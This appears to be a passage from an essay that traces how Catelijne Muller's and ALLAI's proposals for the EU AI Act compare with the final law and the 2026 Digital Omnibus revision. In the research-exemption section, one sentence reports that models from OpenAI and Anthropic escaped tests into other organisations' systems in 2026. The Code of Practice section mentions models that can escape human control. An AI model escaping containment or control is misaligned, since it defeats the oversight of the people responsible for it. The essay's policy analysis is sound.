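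AI has improved enormously since 2022, so the argument that it isn't capable enough is now much weaker. The other reason does not depend on ability. A defendant may be entitled to a judge who can answer for the sentence, even if a machine would sentence more consistently. But this reason does not justify every field on Muller's list. Few customers would feel wronged if software refused them a small overdraft, as long as a person could reconsider.

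The Act contains no general rule of this kind. According to Recital 61, AI may support judges but should not replace them, and people must take the final decision. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves. The binding rules are much narrower. Under Articles 5 and 26, the police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a remote biometric identification system.

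Muller also compared the draft's requirements for high-risk systems with the Ethics Guidelines and found five things missing: human agency, privacy, fairness and non-discrimination, explainability, and social and environmental well-being. Other laws covered some of these in part, but she thought adding them to the Act would extend human rights protection further into the private sector. She argued that good data and human oversight are not enough to prevent discrimination, because designers' choices can also introduce bias. Recital 27 of the final Act mentions all seven of the Guidelines' requirements as non-binding principles, while Article 10 obliges providers to examine their data for bias and take measures against it.

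There is some tension between Muller's view that meeting requirements often fails to make a system safe and her call for more requirements. Nathalie Smuha, who had coordinated the expert group for the Commission, went further with Ahmed-Rengers and other colleagues. Their paper, *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* (2021), objected that the proposal treated fundamental rights too much like technical risks that a provider can manage. The same criticism applies to Muller's longer list of requirements.

 

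To address this problem, the EESC wanted a rule for cases where it is clear in advance that the requirements will not reduce the risk enough. Article 9 now obliges providers to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it covers only risks that they can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. It therefore excludes risks that no design can remove, such as the harm of being scored at all. Under Article 82, authorities can still act against a system that complies with the Act but remains dangerous. Muller and Schöppl had criticised the draft version of that rule because it applied only after the system had reached the market.

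### Outside assessment

Under the proposal, providers would assess nearly all stand-alone high-risk systems themselves. Muller thought they would reduce complex requirements to a list of yes-or-no questions, and she wanted an independent body to assess every high-risk system.

The Commission defended self-assessment in its proposal. It argued that AI was a young and fast-moving field, that expertise in auditing it was only beginning to build up, and that enforcement after release would deal with failures. This was a serious argument in 2021, since an outside body without expertise may just charge a fee to repeat the provider's own checks. Muller's own Assessment List also relied on self-assessment, but its users had little reason to cheat because the list was voluntary, while providers have an obvious reason to cheat on an assessment they must pass before they can sell.

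The final Article 43 keeps self-assessment for all listed uses except biometrics. Even for biometrics, providers can assess themselves if they have fully applied harmonised European standards. Muller and Schöppl warned that industry dominates the bodies that write such standards, because other groups lack access or money. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to more uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough qualified assessors. It would make sense to begin with policing and benefits, where the people affected cannot choose another provider.

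### Rights of the people affected

The proposal gave no rights to people subject to an AI system's decisions and did not define them as a group. Muller and Schöppl pointed out that people can use a right to an explanation only if they know a system was involved. The EESC asked for a way to complain and obtain redress.

The final Act does much better here. Article 26 requires organisations to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 85 lets anyone complain to the supervisory authority about a breach. The authority must take the complaint into account but does not have to award the person anything.

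### The exemption and the impact assessment

In July 2023, Parliament and the Council were negotiating over an extra test for high-risk status. Parliament wanted a listed system to count as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk, and the Council wanted to exempt systems whose output was purely accessory to a decision. ALLAI's *AIA Trilogue Topics* opposed both ideas as vague and open to abuse. It cited the Dutch benefits scandal, in which some people had argued that the risk model was merely accessory. A provider could have made the same argument to avoid the requirements.

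ALLAI's position did not prevail. Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) reported that negotiators agreed on the wording of Article 6 in October 2023. A listed system is now not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk and, for example, performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The provider itself decides whether its system meets these conditions.

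The exemption's limits address much of ALLAI's objection. A listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, and this rule would probably have covered the Dutch model, which scored individual applicants. Providers must also document their reasoning and register exempted systems. The Commission proposed dropping the registration duty, but Parliament and the Council kept it in a simpler form, according to *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026). In draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission said that a provider cannot obtain the exemption simply by adding a human to the process, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

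ALLAI published a brief on fundamental rights impact assessments in October 2023, shortly before negotiators discussed them. ALLAI's *AIA topics* describes its subject as AI's impact on fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment, but Article 27 of the AI Act covers only fundamental rights. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Before first using a system, they must describe how and how often they will use it, whom it may harm, how people will oversee it and what they will do if harm occurs.

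This assessment is the closest the Act comes to ALLAI's "question zero", because it takes place before anyone uses the system. But none of the listed items covers whether the organisation needs the system, and a bad result does not oblige the organisation to stop. Ordinary private employers do not have to make the assessment.

### Her requests and the final text

| Request | The Act in 2026 | Granted? |
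|---|---|---|
| Ban harmful manipulation, including harm to democracy | Article 5 covers significant harm to people | Partly |
| Ban private social scoring | Article 5 covers all organisations | Yes, with a different test |
| Ban nearly all biometric recognition | Article 5 bans some uses; Article 26 restricts police searches of recordings | Partly |
| Ban AI decisions on hiring, dismissal and court cases | High-risk; recital 61 leaves final judgments to people | No |
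| Add the five missing requirements | Recital 27 mentions them; Article 10 addresses bias | Mostly no |
| Outside assessment of all high-risk systems | Article 43 requires it only for some biometric systems | No |
| No extra test for high-risk status | Article 6 has an exemption, but not for profiling | No |
| Assess the impact on fundamental rights first | Article 27 requires this of some organisations | Partly |
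| Information, explanation and complaints | Articles 26, 85 and 86 | Largely |

Even where the Act matches one of Muller's requests, she may not have caused the match. The data protection authorities called for biometric bans three months before the EESC voted, and Smuha and colleagues published their criticism in August 2021. Avaaz (2023), a campaign group, pressed for fundamental rights impact assessments. Equinet and ENNHRI (2023), which represent more than 60 national equality and human rights authorities, wanted strong protection in Article 6. DOT Europe (2023), an industry association, pushed the other way and wanted profiling to count as high-risk only when it has significant legal effects. Showing that Muller made the difference would require evidence from the negotiations, such as an amendment that its drafters took from her opinion.

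## What the AI Act should cover: general-purpose models, research, security and the 2026 revision

Muller also addressed the scope of the AI Act, because its rules don't protect people from the systems it excludes. ALLAI's *AIA in-depth*, a series of papers on the 2021 proposal, argues that the exclusions weakened the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights and that lawmakers should reconsider them.

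She took this argument to a European Parliament hearing on 21 March 2022 (European Parliament, 2022). There she objected to leaving high-risk systems already in use, AI in research and development, and general-purpose AI out of the Act, according to ALLAI's *Catelijne speaks at European Parliament on AI Act*. Parliament's co-rapporteur, Dragoș Tudorache, wanted "as few exclusions as possible", as Jones (2022) reported in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*. That September, Muller and Schöppl told the Bundestag that excluding transport and national security was also a mistake.

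### Systems in use, transport, research and national security

The draft exempted high-risk systems sold before the rules took effect, unless their design or purpose later changed significantly. Product law usually works this way, since a company cannot easily rebuild what it sold years ago. But a benefits office could keep using an old risk model to make decisions about people for a decade. Article 111 of the final Act keeps the exemption but requires systems used by public authorities to comply by August 2030. Muller and Schöppl had also criticised a temporary exemption for the EU's border databases, which hold data on many asylum seekers. That exemption runs until the end of 2030.

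The Commission preferred to add AI requirements for aircraft, vehicles, ships and railways to each sector's own safety rules over time. Muller and Schöppl found this confusing, because the Act did apply to lifts, toys and medical devices, which also have strict rules of their own. They warned that the Act would not cover AI for airport surveillance, for hiring aviation staff or for monitoring drivers until the sector rules changed. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* shows that the final text keeps the exclusion but limits it to high-risk AI related to the products themselves. The Act therefore treats an airline's hiring software as high-risk, like any other employer's, but mostly does not apply to a driver-monitoring system built into a car.

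Muller and Schöppl objected to a research exemption because AI does not tend to "stay" in the lab. Researchers publish their code on platforms such as GitHub, where anyone can take it for a high-risk use, and in most cases only the new provider then checks whether the result complies. Muller and Schöppl proposed copying REACH, the EU regulation on chemicals, which defines scientific research and makes special arrangements for it. REACH counts work as scientific research only if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Requiring controlled conditions would work well for AI too, but limiting quantity would not, because one published model can have a million copies by the next day.

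The arguments for the exemption, which prevailed, were freedom of science and the burden of paperwork for experiments that mostly come to nothing. Recital 25, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the Act excludes systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as the development of products before they reach the market. The exclusion for product development does not cover tests under real-world conditions. It is less clear how the Act treats a powerful model that a company uses only internally, since its definition of putting a system into service includes a provider's own use. The incidents of 2026, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of tests and into other organisations' systems, make Muller's objection look stronger than it did in 2022.

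Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states alone, and the German government wanted separate rules for its security agencies. Muller and Schöppl replied that the Act regulates products, not national security. REACH and motor vehicle rules also affect security agencies, and nobody excludes them from those rules. They added that the EU has no agreed definition of national security, and that excluding it from the Act could give member states an exclusive power over AI that the treaties do not grant.

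The last point is weak because an exclusion that cannot change the treaties cannot give the states a new power either. The comparison with REACH is better, but it shows only that the EU may regulate such products, not that it must. The missing definition is the main problem, since a government can stretch "national security" to cover ordinary policing. The final Act excludes AI that is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* cites Article 4(2) as a reason. The Act does apply if the police use the same system for law enforcement, but it still doesn't define national security.

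### General-purpose AI

The 2021 proposal sorted systems by their intended purpose, which does not work for a model that can be used for almost anything. Some governments wanted to exempt general-purpose AI. At the 2022 hearing, Muller compared it to a chemical, whose maker may not know how people will use it but still has responsibilities. Muller and Schöppl also advised against giving general-purpose AI its own definition because they thought this would create loopholes.

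Her alternative came from product safety law. Muller (2023), in *AIA topics General Purpose AI*, proposed that if a provider can reasonably foresee a high-risk use of its system, the system should count as high-risk. Her main reason was that many products are increasingly built on a few models, so an error in one model spreads to every product that uses it. She also checked who could meet each of the draft's requirements. The original provider has to build in some of these, such as the ability to log what the system does. If that provider has no duty to do so, a small company building a medical product on the model may be unable to comply.

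This is a strong argument for putting duties on model providers, but the foreseeability test would have applied to nearly every capable model. Anyone can foresee that people will use a large language model to sort job applications. Muller accepted that general-purpose systems might always have to meet the high-risk requirements, even for harmless uses, and thought this would raise their quality. She did not examine whether they could meet the requirements, and wrote that if they could not, they would fail to comply no matter who was responsible. Her proposal might therefore have kept the language models of 2023 off the European market, an outcome she did not defend.

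In May 2023 Muller moved some way towards a separate regime. *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales* (Muller, 2023) repeats the high-risk argument, but in it she welcomed Parliament's plan for special duties on "foundation models", the large models on which companies build other products. The plan would have required providers to reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, check their data for bias, limit energy use and register their models.

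National governments disagreed so sharply about these models that the negotiations nearly stalled. Germany and Italy opposed stricter rules in December 2023 and France tried to block them, according to Taylor Wessing (2024). A common argument against such rules was that the risk lies in how people use a model, so the law should regulate that use.

The final Act gives general-purpose models their own definition and chapter, which Muller had advised against in 2022. Every provider must document its model, give companies that build on it information about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm from the most capable models, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. These duties apply from August 2025 for new models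 and from August 2027 for older ones, as Gil Gasiola (2025) explains in *The GPAI Code of Practice*.

The AI Act places duties on model providers, as Muller wanted, but not the high-risk requirements she sought for them. A company that builds a high-risk product on a model receives documentation from the provider, but it cannot require the provider to add logging or a means of human oversight. Parliament had proposed a duty to reduce risks, but the final Act applies it only to models with systemic risk. ALLAI said in its 2024 press release that it had advised co-rapporteur Brando Benifei on general-purpose AI, so it may have had some influence on this part of the law.

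### Open-source AI

Parliament also wanted to exempt open-source AI components, which anyone may use and change, unless they were part of a banned, high-risk or medium-risk system. The exemption did not cover foundation models. In September 2023, ALLAI objected that nobody had settled what "open source" meant for AI, so companies could claim the label to escape the law. It gave the example of a freely shared dataset that represents some groups badly and makes a high-risk system discriminate. ALLAI did not oppose every exemption, but it asked for a strict definition, a separate decision about each duty, and a way to intervene when a component becomes too dangerous.

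Developers had a reasonable opposing case, since a volunteer who publishes a small model earns nothing from it and cannot pay for compliance. Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement with Hugging Face, GitHub and others, called for rules that keep safeguards and protect the value of open development.

The result is fairly close to what ALLAI asked for. The Act exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk, banned or require a transparency notice. Providers of open-source models do not have to write technical documentation, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. To qualify for this exemption, they must let others use, change and share the model and publish its parameters. Models with systemic risk do not qualify.

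### The Code of Practice

The chapter on general-purpose models is short, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out in detail how providers can comply. Independent experts wrote the code in several drafts, and Muller took part in the working groups.

ALLAI's *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024), on the code's first draft, called for providers to be required to answer "question zero", whether the model should be built at all, and to abandon models that pose a systemic risk. It proposed seven more systemic risks, including job losses, environmental damage, loss of human autonomy and providers that become too big to fail. It also rejected lighter safety duties for small companies, because a model's danger does not depend on the size of the company that makes it.

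The third draft of the AI Code of Practice, of March 2025, made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights optional. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) warned that outside assessors would then look only at the risks providers had chosen to identify. On 25 June, more than 40 signatories, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen urging her to resist lobbying against the Code, according to CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*. Muller co-signed this June letter.

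The Commission published the final Code in July. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) called it "a broadly positive step forward" and welcomed that fundamental rights were no longer secondary. That is a little generous, because the four risks the Code singles out for particular attention do not include fundamental rights or any of ALLAI's seven additions. The four are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

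ALLAI mainly criticised the Act for letting providers decide for themselves which systemic risks are "acceptable". It held that none are, and saw only commercial reasons to release a model that has shown it can escape human control or help people make such weapons. Taken literally, this position would rule out any model capable enough to pose systemic risk, because no safeguard reduces the risk to zero. It also fits badly with Muller's comparisons with aeroplanes and medicines, which authorities approve although both sometimes kill people.

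Her more convincing objection is that companies should not decide how much risk the public bears. This objection applies the human-in-command principle to AI models, and it would hold even if companies judged the risks well. ALLAI proposed that providers at least show what public benefit justifies the risk. The Code requires providers to decide whether to continue developing a model, but they base that decision on the level of risk and make it themselves.

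Some of ALLAI's other criticisms are about loopholes. A provider can skip outside evaluation if it declares its model "similarly safe" to one already on the market, or if it can't find a suitable evaluator. Providers must send the EU's AI Office a report before release, but Muller and Teilhard De Chardin point out in *GPAI Code of Practice* that providers do not need the office's approval. ALLAI also thought the threshold for presuming systemic risk, 10²⁵ computing operations in training, would miss smaller but well-optimised models. The Act partly deals with this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold.

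Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety section, and Meta refused. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November 2026 the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred and what they had changed since. In the same month, The Future Society and others complained to EU leaders that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves, much as ALLAI had warned.

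### The 2026 revision

The Digital Omnibus on AI reopened the question of scope. One proposal was to move products such as medical devices, toys, lifts and machines from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Like cars and aircraft, these products would then have faced AI requirements only once legislators had written them into each sector's law.

ALLAI and eight other organisations opposed this in *Offener Brief* (2026), an open letter of 11 March. They wanted to keep the Act "horizontal", with one set of rules across sectors. They argued that separate rules would bring more bureaucracy, that most product laws contained no AI requirements, and that a patchwork of rules would make Europe less competitive. ALLAI's *Open Letter* added that the sector rules would have no deadline. The signatories included TÜV and DEKRA, which earn money from testing products and so had an interest in the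 outcome, but the point about deadlines is valid regardless of that interest. BEUC's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) raised similar concerns in April on behalf of consumer groups, doctors and hospitals.

Companies wanted the opposite because they expected to have to document the same product twice. EAIF, which made the case for start-ups in its *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025), also feared that the bodies that certify products would have too much work.

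Legislators largely granted the letter's request. According to Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij's *brAInfood*, a Flemish guide to the new deadlines, only machinery moved to Section B. This is a loss for the signatories, because machinery includes industrial robots and they had warned that the machinery rules do not address data quality or transparency. For the other products, some of the Act's requirements may no longer apply where sector law already protects people equally well.

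The Omnibus made several other changes:

- It delayed the rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028.
- Organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.
- Simpler rules for small companies now extend to somewhat larger ones.
- More providers may process sensitive personal data to detect bias, if they have no other way to do so. ALLAI had wanted to delete the original, narrower permission.
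- Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.

The ban is the ninth in the Act, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. It covers both systems intended to produce such material and those that foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. This is close to the test of foreseeable use that Muller had proposed for general-purpose AI.

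Muller thought the revision as a whole could undermine the Act. "This is the worst time to loosen the reins," she said in ALLAI's announcement of her appointment to the AI Act Advisory Forum in June 2026. The forum started work on 19 June. At its second meeting, on 16 November, it adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata. Members also discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for advice. Uuk's report of the meeting doesn't mention any advice already adopted by the forum.

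### Whether regulation helps innovation

Supporters of the Omnibus argued that the Act was holding back European companies, but Muller has long maintained the reverse. In ALLAI's *Open Letter*, an article on the June 2025 letter, she compared companies that complain about rules to a carmaker who cannot build a car with brakes, and said that "a true innovator designs a car with brakes."

Brakes made cars more useful, and AI that people can trust may likewise find more buyers. But most advocates of simplification object to certifying compliance under two laws, or before the relevant standards have been published, rather than to the safety requirements themselves. Muller's 2024 reply to those who called the rules technically impossible was "try harder", which does not help a company whose problem is paperwork.

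The evidence on compliance costs is thin, and nobody can measure the real costs until the high-risk rules apply. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that an average high-risk system, priced at about €170,000, would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 to check. Together that is 5% to 9% of the price, which most companies could probably bear. But a company without a quality management system would also have to set one up, which a supporting study estimated would cost €193,000 to €330,000.

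The forecasts complicate Muller's argument that the Act creates a level playing field. Common rules stop a careless company from undercutting a careful one. But a large company spreads the cost of a quality system over many products, while a start-up with one product may pay more for the system than the product is worth. Muller and Schöppl therefore wanted substantial financial help for small companies. Such help seems better than lowering the standard, at least where the product can do serious harm.

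Legal certainty is also less of an advantage than she suggested. In a survey that the Bundestag presented to her in 2022, 49% of businesses called legal uncertainty an obstacle to using AI. The Act was supposed to remove this uncertainty, but the technical standards came late, and EAIF pointed to earlier studies finding that they would take at least 12 months to implement. Some delay was therefore reasonable. But the Omnibus also has a drawback, because companies that prepared early have now learned that they may be better off waiting.

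In 2022, Muller and Schöppl saw signs that the United States and Japan were following Europe. Four years later, according to Uuk, the EU had still not persuaded Donald Trump to back a global agreement on AI. ALLAI observed that the Code of Practice formalises the existing safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so in that case much of the influence ran from foreign companies to the EU.

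The dispute also divided the EESC, which had adopted Muller's 2017 opinion almost unanimously. In January 2025 it voted on an opinion on "pro-worker AI" by Franca Salis-Madinier, a French member of the Workers' Group. The Employers' Group proposed a counter-opinion, which lost by 112 votes to 136, with 11 abstentions, but won enough support for the committee to append it to the opinion. According to BIA's *EESC Employers' Group lodges counter-opinion*, the employers wanted the EU to add no new rules and to enforce existing law so that companies follow the "human in command" principle.

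The employers also warned that changing the rules before they had taken effect would send "a very negative message" to investors. Out-Law News reported that later that year, business leaders asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on the Act and further simplification. If changing the rules early unsettles investors, it should do so whether the change adds duties or removes them.
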